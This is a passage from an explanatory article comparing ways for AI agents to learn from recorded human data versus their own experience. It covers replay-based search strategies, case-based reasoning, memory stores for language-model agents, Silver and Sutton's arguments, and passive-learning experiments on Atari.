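The proof builds on a combination lock. Suppose a repair has ten steps, with three possible actions at each. Only one action at each step leads to the next, the other two lead to a dead end, and the reward comes only after all ten correct actions. Recorders who choose at random will succeed about once in $3^{10}=59{,}049$ attempts. An agent that can act for itself needs at most 30 attempts, because it can remember which actions worked and try the alternatives at the next step.

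In the worst case, even a log from competent recorders doesn't help. If the recorders' policy is already within $2\varepsilon$ of the best, getting within $\varepsilon$ can still take exponentially many trajectories, even with pessimism.

These results concern the hardest environments, though, and many real tasks are easier. The learner needs a manageable amount of data when either the number of steps or the number of situations is small. For a single decision, like the choice of remedy in the server log, passive data collection can work about as well as active experimentation if the recorders try each option often enough.

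Xiao and colleagues also criticise the experimental evidence. They found that the promising results almost always came from data produced by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They call such data unrealistic, and it favours pessimistic methods, which do well by staying close to what the recorders did.

### Replaying recorded searches

Two systems from 2026 apply off-policy evaluation to language-model agents. They improve a short program that directs the agent's work and leave the model's weights unchanged. Microsoft's procedural memory also uses agents' logs but, as Shivam describes it, not to estimate how well a new policy would do.

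The better-known system is Dream-RSI, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-RSI*, designed for agents that make many attempts at a problem, such as writing a faster program. A search strategy decides which attempts to develop further, how many to run in parallel and when to stop. Testing a new strategy on the real problem requires many expensive attempts, so Dream-RSI first tests it on old searches:

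1. A real search produces a tree in which each node is one attempt. The system saves the attempt's files, observations and score.
2. A new strategy starts at the root, with the rest of the tree hidden. In each round, it can extend branches it has already opened or open new ones.
3. The replay reveals the next recorded attempt on each chosen branch. If the branch ends there, it reveals nothing.
4. The strategy gets a higher score for finding good solutions with fewer attempts and for running attempts in parallel.

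An agent reads the results and rewrites the strategy. The best of four versions, including the current one, then directs the next real search, which adds another tree to the collection.

For example, suppose a recorded search had ten branches of eleven attempts each. A new strategy might open every branch, abandon seven of them after three attempts and finish the other three. It would use 54 attempts instead of 110, and the record would show whether it still found the best solution.

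Zheng and colleagues tested Dream-RSI on nine tasks: four involved speeding up programs for graphics chips, three were mathematical problems, one was to write a fast solver for a statistical method called the lasso, and one was to improve the software around a language model. On eight of the tasks, they compared it with the same agent using a fixed strategy.

On two of the graphics-chip tasks, Dream-RSI matched the fixed strategy's results with 2.43 and 1.79 times fewer attempts. On the other two, it produced programs that were 2.09 and 1.44 times faster at a similar cost. In mathematics, it did slightly better on one problem, tied on another and did slightly worse on the third. The software around the language model improved its score on a set of 89 computer tasks from 72.5% to 80.9%, but the team did not run the fixed strategy for comparison because they estimated that doing so would cost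 over $100,000.

Dream-RSI reportedly wrote a better lasso solver than an earlier system, SimpleTES, with up to 162 times fewer agent calls. It made 317 calls, while SimpleTES made 51,200 with a different language model. But the fixed strategy needed only 550, or 93 times fewer than SimpleTES. Replay therefore accounts for a reduction of about 1.7 times, and most of the rest must come from other differences between the systems. Dream-RSI's solver was faster on average than the fixed strategy's only because of one large dataset, and it was slower on the other five. With another model, Dream-RSI used 1,879 calls instead of 3,200, and its solver was faster on five of the six datasets.

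These counts include only calls to the agent that searches for solutions, so they leave out the cost of rewriting the strategy.

Replay can't show what would have happened if the original search had continued an abandoned branch. Nor can it show whether a second attempt from the same starting point would have gone better, even though the agent's results vary between attempts. The replay score measures quality relative to the best solution in the recorded tree, so a strategy can earn credit for finding that solution sooner but not for finding a better one. The order of attempts may also matter, because the agent is instructed to read the proposals from neighbouring attempts before making its own. A recorded success could therefore depend on attempts that the new strategy would have skipped. The real searches between replays partly fill these gaps, but they require the agent to gain more experience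 of its own.

*Dream-COP* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to five optimisation problems, including planning short routes and packing items into as few bins as possible. Its replay counts every request to continue a branch against the strategy, even when the record has no continuation. This works rather like pessimism, since it penalises strategies that rely on unexplored parts of the tree.

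On the route problem, the learned strategies produced programs whose routes averaged 11.6% longer than a strong reference solver's, compared with 17.65% longer for a fixed strategy, and the search took 13.75% fewer steps. When bins had to be packed as items arrived, the gap to a theoretical minimum fell from 2.11% to 1.20%, with 42.5% fewer steps. At one setting on a two-dimensional packing problem, the system used 23.8% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the fixed strategy, even counting the tokens used to learn the strategy.

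Xu and colleagues also tested a version without replay, in which a language model read the same history and wrote one new strategy for each round. On 500 two-dimensional packing problems, the full system used fewer bins than this version on 15, more on 2 and the same number on the other 483. This suggests that replay helped. But the full system also made four calls to the language model before each round and asked for up to sixteen strategies, so some of its small advantage may have come from having more strategies to choose from.

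## The view that past cases should be stored and consulted

On the third view, the agent should keep the records and consult them when it meets a new problem. It finds the most similar past cases, checks what people did and how that turned out, and adapts the most promising solution. Behavioural cloning and offline reinforcement learning instead turn the records into a policy, and the agent then acts without looking at them again.

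Doctors and lawyers often consult past cases. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes a doctor who sees a patient with the same important symptoms as someone he treated two weeks before, so he starts from the earlier diagnosis and treatment. Lawyers use precedents a little differently, because a past case can help either side. HYPO, an early legal program, used precedents to build and assess arguments for both parties instead of producing a single answer.

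The cases can also come from other people. *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, a book by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, discusses a couple who want to hire a nanny. They can't list everything that might go wrong, let alone assign each outcome a probability, but they can ask for references, which describe how each candidate did in other households. They can then give more weight to references from families like their own.

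Aamodt and Plaza argue that it is usually easier to keep a concrete experience than to generalise from it. A new case can be used as soon as it is stored, with no retraining. Storing cases is useful when nobody has a good theory of the task. At Lockheed, for example, workers had to choose which aircraft parts to heat together in a large oven, although different materials needed different heating and cooling. Only a few experienced people could do this well, and they had very few general rules to pass on. A program that looked up earlier successful and unsuccessful loads went into regular use in 1990.

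General Dynamics, which builds ships, first tried writing rules for choosing and adjusting valves, but the rules were brittle and hard to maintain. It then built a case-based system, which reduced the cost of handling unusual problems by about 10% and saved $240,000 in less than a year. These savings were measured against manual procedures, so they don't show how much better the cases were than the rules.

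### The cycle of case-based reasoning

Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into four steps. Suppose a server stops responding after a software update:

1. **Retrieve** the most similar case or cases. The agent finds a report of another server that failed after an update, which an engineer fixed by reinstalling the previous version.
2. **Reuse** the solution, adapting it where the cases differ. This server also runs a database, so the agent plans to shut the database down first.
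3. **Revise** the solution after testing it. On a test machine, the database doesn't start again, so the agent adds a step that repairs its files.
4. **Retain** what may be useful later. The agent stores the new case, including the extra step and the reason for it.

An agent can adapt either the old solution or the method that produced it. To reuse the method, it needs a record of the alternatives the earlier problem-solver considered, the reasons for each choice and the attempts that failed. It can then follow the same reasoning in the new situation without repeating the failed attempts.

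Revision can require some causal knowledge. CHEF, a program that planned recipes, tested each one in an internal model of cooking. If a recipe failed, the program identified the cause, added steps to prevent the failure and stored what it had learned so that it could anticipate similar problems. Outside a simulation, a medical treatment can take months to succeed or fail, and Aamodt and Plaza suggest storing the case in the meantime, marked as not yet evaluated.

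To find out whether an adapted solution works, the agent usually has to try it or have a teacher check it. Case-based reasoning therefore uses other people's experience to choose a starting point, but still relies on some new experience to test the solution.

### Weighing cases against each other

Retrieved cases may point to different actions. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a simple rule for choosing between them. Let $s$ be the present situation, and let each stored case $i$ consist of a situation $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and a number $v_i$ for how good the result was. The value of an action is

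$$U(a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\mathrm{sim}(s,s_i)\,v_i,$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. The agent picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose it finds three relevant cases, and a success counts as $+1$ and a failure as $-1$:

| Past case | Similarity | Result | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A restart failed | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| A restart worked | 0.4 | +1 | +0.4 |
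| A fail-over worked | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

Restarting scores −0.5 and failing over scores +0.5, so the agent fails over. Restoring from backup scores 0 because no stored case involves it.

An untried action always scores 0, so the agent's choice can depend on which results count as negative. If a failure counted as 0 instead of −1, restarting would score +0.4 and look better than an untried remedy. Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret zero as the decision-maker's aspiration level, the result that is just good enough. If the first action an agent tries gives a positive result every time, the agent will keep choosing it and never find out whether another action is better.

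The sum also favours actions that people have tried often. In the book's example, one action scored 1 on each of ten occasions and another scored 4 on each of two. If all the cases are equally similar, the totals are 10 and 8, so the rule picks the worse action. Raising the aspiration level to 2 changes the totals to −10 and +4. The book shows that, under reasonable assumptions about how the aspiration level adjusts, an agent that faces exactly the same problem repeatedly ends up choosing optimally.

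Another solution is to divide each total by the sum of its similarities, which gives a weighted average. For the server log, treating all 1,004 cases as equally similar, the two methods give:

| Remedy | Sum | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart | 516 | 0.645 |
| Fail-over | 106 | 0.53 |
| Restore from backup | 4 | 1 |

The sum ranks restarting far ahead, largely because the engineers did it so often. The average ranks restoring first based on only four cases. Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning addresses this same problem of ranking an action highly on little evidence. Averaging can also give too much weight to a poor match. If the only stored fail-over had worked but had a similarity of 0.01, its average would still be 1, while its sum would be 0.01.

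Both calculations count only past results of the action being considered. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) extends the theory to include the results of similar actions. A successful restore from yesterday's backup could then be evidence for restoring from last week's.

### From case libraries to language-model agents

Builders of early case-based systems had to decide how to describe each case and which features to search by. Language models greatly reduce this work because they can read ordinary case reports. *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use* (2026) cites research in which language models also help to judge similarity and adapt old solutions.

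Reflexion and ExpeL, both from 2023, were early examples of agents that learn through stored text without changing the model's weights. In Reflexion, a language model writes a short comment on why an attempt failed and reads it before trying the same task again. ExpeL collects attempts at many training tasks, compares failures with successes and writes general lessons. On a new task, the agent reads these lessons along with successful attempts at similar tasks.

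Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *REASONINGBANK*, developed this idea into a store that grows while the agent works. It starts empty, and the agent receives one task after another without ever seeing the correct answers:

1. **Judge.** After each attempt, the language model reads the task, the agent's actions, its answer and, for web tasks, the final page. It then labels the attempt a success or a failure.
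2. **Extract.** The model writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. After a success, it explains why the approach worked. After a failure, it explains what went wrong and how to prevent it. Its instructions are to write lessons that would apply beyond the particular website or request.
3. **Store.** The system saves the lessons together with the task and the original trajectory. It doesn't merge or delete anything.
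4. **Retrieve.** For a new task, the system finds the most similar past task. It does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar numbers.
5. **Apply.** The agent receives the lessons from that task as part of its instructions. At each step, it has to discuss whether to use each lesson before it acts.

In one test, a user asked for the date of their first purchase on a shopping site. Without the store of past cases, the agent looked only at a list of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With it, the agent used a lesson from an earlier task, went through the full order history and found the right date. On another shopping task, using the stored cases cut the number of steps from 29 to 10.

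Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on 684 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also needed fewer steps. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 57.4%. Gains on a third benchmark, Mind2Web, were less useful in practice. When the tasks came from unfamiliar domains, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right action at 36.6% of steps instead of 31.9%, but it got every step right in only 1.6% of tasks, up from 1.0%.

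These models date from 2025, and stronger ones may gain more or less from a store. The attempts in the store were also the agent's own, so the results don't show how much it would learn from another agent's.

The judge was right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found that the agent's success rate was similar when the judge's accuracy was between 70% and 90%, and highest when the judge was perfect. A mistaken label therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a lesson, although a wrong lesson may stay in the store for a long time.

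The team also had the agent make five attempts at each task and compare them before writing any lessons, which makes it easier to see which differences between attempts mattered. A language model then picked the best of the five. The success rate on the shopping tasks was 55.1%, compared with 52.4% when the system drew lessons from each attempt separately and 42.2% with five attempts but no store.

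### Trajectories or lessons

ReasoningBank's lessons are one of several possible formats. The team compared them with Synapse, which gives the agent whole trajectories, and AWM, which turns common patterns into reusable workflows. All three used the same method of retrieval. The figures are success rates on WebArena:

| Model | No store | Trajectories | Workflows | Lessons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
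| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

Lessons did best with all three models, but the comparison isn't quite even. Synapse (trajectories) and AWM (workflows) learned only from successes, while ReasoningBank (lessons) also learned from failures. When all three methods used only successes on the 187 shopping tasks, trajectories scored 40.6%, workflows 44.4% and lessons 46.5%, compared with 39.0% without a store. Lessons then beat workflows by about four tasks. Much of ReasoningBank's advantage may therefore come from its use of failures rather than from the format alone.

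Whole trajectories also take longer to read. An agent with no store used about 50,800 tokens per task. This rose to 58,500 with trajectories and 59,400 with workflows, but only to 53,100 with lessons. Writing the lessons took about 3% of the total, which the agent offset by using fewer tokens to choose its actions. When Aamodt and Plaza wrote, generalising from a case took much more effort than storing it. A language model can generalise with little effort, although the result may be wrong.

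A trajectory preserves details whose importance may become clear only later, such as the exact command an engineer typed or the error message that followed. But an agent may have trouble telling which details mattered. A workflow keeps the order of the steps, which helps only if tasks follow a routine. Ouyang and colleagues left AWM out of the software tests because the agent could type any command, so there were few fixed routines to extract. A lesson gives the reason for an action and can apply to tasks with quite different steps, though its reader can't see what it is based on.

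*Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) treats cases as sources of knowledge to distil rather than as examples to show the agent. But a store can keep both the distilled lessons and the original cases. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026) link every lesson to the trajectory it came from. If a lesson causes trouble, people can check whether the original attempt supports it.

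Fang and colleagues also extract different lessons from different kinds of attempt. Suppose an agent has to empty an online shopping cart and then buy something. If it succeeds but removes the old items one by one, the lesson is to use the command that empties the whole cart. If checkout fails because there is no payment method, and the agent adds one and retries, the lesson describes how to recover. If checkout goes smoothly because the agent checked the cart, address and payment method first, the lesson is to make those checks. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, the system raised one measure of success by up to 14.3 percentage points on new tasks.

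### Which similarities matter

This approach depends on finding the right cases. A doctor should recall patients with similar symptoms and ignore irrelevant similarities such as hair. People usually know this much in medicine, but in other tasks it can be hard to tell which similarities matter.

In the example with three cases, the failed restart had a similarity of 0.9. Suppose it scored high because that server was the same model as the current one, while the successful restart was on a different model with the same error message as the current one. If the error message matters more, the similarities might be 0.3 for the failure and 0.9 for the success. Restarting would then score +0.6 and beat failing over, even though the cases and their results are the same.

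Early researchers had two main ways of judging whether cases were similar. One was to compare cases by what explains their features. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, searched mainly by the underlying states in a causal model of the disease and only secondarily by the observed symptoms, so two patients with different symptoms could match if the same problem caused both. The other was to learn which features matter. PATDEX, a program for technical diagnosis, gave each feature a weight for each diagnosis and adjusted the weights after successes and failures.

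Both answers require some of the work that storing cases was meant to avoid. A causal model is general knowledge that someone has to supply, and learned weights are a generalisation from many cases.

Embeddings need neither, which makes them convenient for language-model agents. But they may capture a text's topic better than the detail that determines what to do. "The server stopped because its disk is full" and "the server stopped because its disk has failed" would probably have similar embeddings, yet deleting old files helps only with the first.

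Agents tend to follow past examples closely, so a poorly matched one can do real harm. Retrieving more cases doesn't necessarily help. On ReasoningBank's shopping tasks, the success rate was 49.7% with lessons from one past task, but fell to 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest the additional lessons may have conflicted or added noise.

One remedy is to change the descriptions the system searches. Fang and colleagues split trajectories into parts, such as logging in and fetching data, and remove names and other specifics from each part's description. The system can then match lessons about logging in even if they come from very different tasks. It can also have a language model choose the lessons, which lets the model reason about the context but requires an extra call.

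Similar cases may also all have the same result. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes an agent that plays games and looks up eight past positions before each move. If all eight come from lost games, the agent learns what to avoid but not what to do instead. The system therefore picks about half from cases with a positive result and half from the rest, and fills any gaps with the next most similar cases. This lets the agent compare different results, though some of the cases may be less similar to its current position.

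*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) combines several remedies in a system called ReMe. Each lesson includes a description of when to use it, which the system uses for search. A language model can then reorder the results to suit the task and rewrite them as a single piece of advice, which corresponds to the adaptation step in Aamodt and Plaza's cycle.

ReMe also keeps a track record for each lesson. If the system has retrieved a lesson $f$ times and the agent succeeded on $u$ of those occasions, it deletes the lesson when

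$$f\ge\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{u}{f}\le\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is a minimum number of uses and $\beta$ is a minimum success rate. This removes lessons that keep turning up without helping, but it can also remove good advice about difficult tasks. Suppose a lesson raises the success rate on a hard type of task from 5% to 20%. If $\beta$ is 30%, the system will probably delete it, because the rule doesn't consider how often the agent would have succeeded without the lesson.

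Cao and colleagues tested ReMe with three sizes of the Qwen3 model on AppWorld and on BFCL-V3, a test of using software tools. With the smallest model, at 8 billion parameters, the average success rate on AppWorld rose from 15.0% without a store to 17.1% with a fixed store and 24.7% with one that ReMe kept updating. On BFCL-V3, it rose from 40.3% without a store to 44.5% with the fixed store and 45.2% with the updated one. A store can also lower performance. Two other memory systems, A-Mem and LangMem, reduced the small model's success rate on AppWorld to 13.0% and 11.5%.

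The team also reports that the small model with ReMe outperformed a 14-billion-parameter model without a store. It did so on AppWorld, scoring 24.7% against 22.6%, but on BFCL-V3 the larger model led 48.7% to 45.2%. Averaged over both benchmarks, the small model did slightly worse on single attempts. Its average was higher only when one success in four attempts was enough, and then by less than half a percentage point.

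## The view that an agent must learn by acting for itself

The attempts stored in ReasoningBank were all the agent's own. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents must learn mostly from their own experience to surpass people. David Silver led the development of Google DeepMind's Go-playing programs, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think it probably can't go much further.

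### Why human records may not be enough

One of Silver and Sutton's arguments is that most of the human data that could improve a strong model in mathematics, programming and science had already been used for training by 2025 or soon would be. Records also cannot contain a theorem or a technology that nobody has discovered. Silver and Sutton say that progress from human data alone is demonstrably slowing, but they give no measurements. The claim is also hard to check now that developers combine imitation with trial and error.

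An agent that learns from records also picks up the assumptions of the people who made them. Silver and Sutton imagine training an agent on human reasoning from other periods. Trained on records from 5,000 years ago, it might explain a physical problem by spirits; on those from 1,000 years ago, by God; and on those from 300 years ago, by Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these explanations by forming hypotheses, running experiments and looking at the results. An agent that can't do this is limited to what the people it learned from believed.

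This argument is a little weaker if, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, records include the results of experiments. But an agent that only reads records can't choose the next experiment, and people may not have thought it worth running the experiment that would refute an assumption they share.

The data also have to improve as the agent does. Once the company's agent can handle every common fault in the server log, it learns little from more of the same log, but its own attempts keep producing examples of what it still gets wrong. Silver and Sutton expect a strong agent to also outgrow any fixed procedure for generating artificial data.

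Silver and Sutton have a similar worry about rewards. If experts rate an agent's proposals before anyone tries them, the agent can't find out that a strategy is better than the experts think. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of the agent's actions. For example, a cake recipe would be rated by someone who has eaten the cake rather than by an expert who has only read the recipe.

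Their broad definition of learning from experience includes both changing a network's weights and adapting to feedback that the model reads while it works. ReasoningBank would therefore qualify, although its model's weights never change.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and became stronger than the version that had beaten Lee.

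AlphaGo Zero learned in a loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. It saves each position, along with the moves the search preferred and the eventual winner.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict both, and the improved network plays the next games.

For a position $s$, let $p(a)$ be the search's preference for move $a$, let $z$ be the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), and let $v$ be the network's estimate of that result. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

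$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a p(a)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The network is trained by behavioural cloning, with the program's own search as the expert. Searching ahead usually finds a better move than the network would choose without it, so the network is copying a slightly stronger player. The search improves as the network does, whereas a library of human games stays at the same standard.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, and Silver and Sutton credit it with new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. In a 2026 podcast from the investment firm Sequoia, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says he felt vindicated by the success of these programs. He adds that it could have gone either way, because prior knowledge can help.

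Go suits this method unusually well, though. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, the rules determine who won, and losing does no harm. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this type never progressed from closed problems to open-ended ones with many loosely defined goals.

Their more recent example, AlphaProof, learned from both records and its own experience. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

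### What the two have founded since

Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion and has since hired four of his former DeepMind colleagues. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes a system meant to discover all knowledge through its own experience, without pre-training or imitation. This plan is stricter than AlphaProof's. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source.

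Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*, the lab wants algorithms that learn in real time "without storing or replaying data". An agent like this would learn from each event as it happened and keep no case library or log, even of its own actions.

On the podcast, Sutton and Javed argue that an agent would need to keep learning for itself even if human data were unlimited. The world is so much more complex than any agent, they say, that whatever an agent learns is a rough approximation, which it must keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton calls relying on synthetic data "a big mistake", since a program that generates data can only describe a much smaller world. Some knowledge also can't come from anyone else. Javed says that if he moved his mouth exactly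 as Sutton does to say "Paris", a very different sound would come out.

The interviewers objected that people learn at school what would take far longer to learn by experience. Sutton and Javed largely agreed. Javed wants an agent's experience to include human culture, and Sutton expects future agents to begin as copies of trained ones and keep learning. Sutton would therefore allow prior knowledge, but he objects to models whose weights stop changing once people start using them.

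Continuing to change the weights is technically difficult. Javed says updating a whole network on one new example damages what it learned earlier. He and Sutton propose giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights hardly change, and regularly adding new units with random weights. They hope to have much better methods within a couple of years.

### Two learners and one stream of data

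Experimental evidence for this view includes a 1963 study in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled pairs of kittens so that one kitten's walking moved them both. The two received the same visual input, but only the active kitten in each pair learned to use its sight properly.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tried the same idea with programs that play Atari video games. They trained pairs of agents with the same learning rule, a version of Q-learning, and networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The active agent chose every action, and the passive agent learned from the resulting data, in the same batches and the same order. Training lasted for 200 rounds of a million steps, and after each round the team compared the scores the two agents got when playing on their own.

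The passive agents generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for their active partners. After 100 million steps, the two agents disagreed about the best action in an average of more than 75% of situations across 57 games. They usually gave similar values to the action the active agent preferred, but agreed less about the other actions. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overrated some actions, and the error grew during training.

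If the active agent picks one of 18 moves at random 1% of the time and otherwise plays its favourite, it plays any particular unfavoured move only about once in 1,800 steps. A passive agent that overrates that move will seldom see data that could correct the mistake, whereas an active agent with the same wrong estimate would soon play the move and find out.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether the passive agents only had trouble getting started. They copied an agent that already played well, froze the original and trained the copy on data the original generated. The copy started with the same weights as the original, so the data initially matched its own behaviour. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games.

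### Separating three possible causes

One suspect was the way errors spread through the targets in Q-learning. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's targets:

$$Q_P(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\bar Q_A\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_A(s',a')\big).$$

Here $P$ and $A$ stand for the passive and active agents, and the bar marks a slightly older copy of the network. The passive agent stopped overrating actions relative to the active agent, but it still learned effectively only in the easiest games. The team also trained copies of good agents only to predict the total reward that had followed each recorded action, so the targets contained no estimates. The copies predicted these rewards well but played terribly. The spread of errors through the targets therefore makes the problem worse, but it isn't the main cause.

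The data was another possible cause of the passive agent's weaker performance. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent did much better relative to it. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, made no substantial difference, presumably because it didn't add new kinds of action to the data. Giving the passive agent a longer history of play helped somewhat, mostly by slowing its decline.

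The network's tendency to generalise also mattered. A neural network estimates the values of rare actions partly from those of common ones, and these estimates may be wrong. Ostrovski and colleagues had the two agents share the lower layers of their networks, and only the active agent's training could change those layers. The passive agent did better the more layers they shared, and it matched the active agent when it trained only its final layer. Extra training on the same data made passive agents worse, so they weren't simply undertrained.

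The failure thus seems to come from combining a flexible network with data that seldom include alternative actions. If so, a record should be more useful when it also covers the actions that the performer rejected. In an experiment that supports this, the passive agent learned to reproduce the active agent's values for every possible action, including those the active agent hadn't taken. This closed most of the gap between the two agents, and all of it in some games. The server log lists what the engineers did, but not how well they thought each alternative would have worked.

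A modest amount of its own experience also helped the passive agent. In this test both agents played, and the passive one trained on a mixture of its own data and its partner's. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the data was its own, and closed at 50%. This is unusually direct evidence for the value of an agent's own experience, because only the source of the data changed, not the learning rule.

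However, the passive agents had no safeguard such as pessimism. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data unless training is strongly constrained. Conservative Q-learning adds such a constraint, so its successes don't contradict the tandem results.

### The reply from large and varied logs

In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), however, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues reported strong Atari results from learners that never played during training. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that these learners did better than the standard passive agent because their log was larger. Agarwal's team used the data from an agent's entire training, about 200 million steps, whereas the standard passive agent drew on only the latest million at any time.

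An agent's entire training history includes play at every level from beginner to expert, so it contains many actions that the finished agent would rarely take. Ostrovski and colleagues found that this variety could matter more than the quantity of data. A copy trained on an unlimited supply of new data from one frozen policy got worse faster than a copy trained on a fixed set of one million steps from an agent that was still learning.

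If this carries over to the server log, the company should keep the records of interventions its engineers made as trainees. A log of only their routine work as experienced engineers would be expert but narrow, like the data from the frozen agent.

The learning rule may also explain part of the disagreement. Agarwal's team got better offline results from a rule that estimates the whole range of possible rewards than from one that estimates only the average. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave a passive agent the rule that estimates the whole range, it did significantly better in some games and worse in others. The two studies don't establish whether a varied enough log could completely replace an agent's own experience.

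### Trying alternatives at the expert's decision points

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations with a limited amount of trial and error. Many tasks for language-model agents have no reliable reward. For instance, a website may accept a form without indicating whether every field was correct. But an agent can still see what happens when it acts differently from the expert.

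At each situation $s_i$ in a demonstration, the model proposes several alternatives to the expert's action $a_i$. The system carries out each alternative $a_i^j$ and records the resulting situation, $s_i^j$. For example, if the expert entered a valid date on a flight-booking site, the model might propose an invalid one, and the system would record the error message. Zhang and colleagues use these observations in two ways.

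In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict what each action leads to:

$$L_{\text{world}}=-\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta(s_i^j\mid s_i,a_i^j).$$

The model then trains on the expert's actions by ordinary behavioural cloning. It uses the same weights to predict both the environment and the expert's actions, so what it learns about the environment can also affect how it acts.

In self-reflection, the model compares the results of the expert's action and the alternative, and writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's choice was better. It then learns to produce the explanation and the expert's action together:

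$$L_{\text{reflect}}=-\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta(c_i^j,a_i\mid s_i).$$

Suppose a shopper wants a shirt for under \$20, and the expert picks a blue one for \$15. The agent tries a red one for \$30 and writes that the shirt matches the requested colour but exceeds the budget. This explanation contains a general rule about respecting budgets that is missing from the expert's click alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods in eight environments with three language models. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The figures are success rates, except for SearchQA, where they measure how closely the answers match the correct ones.

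| Environment | Task | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld | Science experiments | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| BFCLv3 | Using software tools | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Tau-Bench | Using tools in several domains | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
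| SearchQA | Answering questions by searching | 41.0% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite | Using websites | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods also beat imitation in every environment with the other two models. Self-reflection helped most with long plans and strict requirements, such as when planning a trip that has to meet several conditions. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, world modelling raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%, a larger gain than on familiar ones.

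The agents also needed fewer demonstrations. Learning from their own attempts plus an eighth of the demonstrations on WebShop, or half on ALFWorld, gave better results than imitation with all of them. Needing fewer demonstrations matters when expert time is the main constraint, though each extra attempt also takes time.

Self-reflection worked because the model had seen what the alternatives led to. When a comparison model explained the expert's actions without seeing those outcomes, training on its explanations lowered its success rate from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld. Some of its explanations may have included invented facts. The explanations that helped Lampinen and colleagues' agents came from people who had designed the task and knew the answer.

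### Whether the data need to be the agent's own

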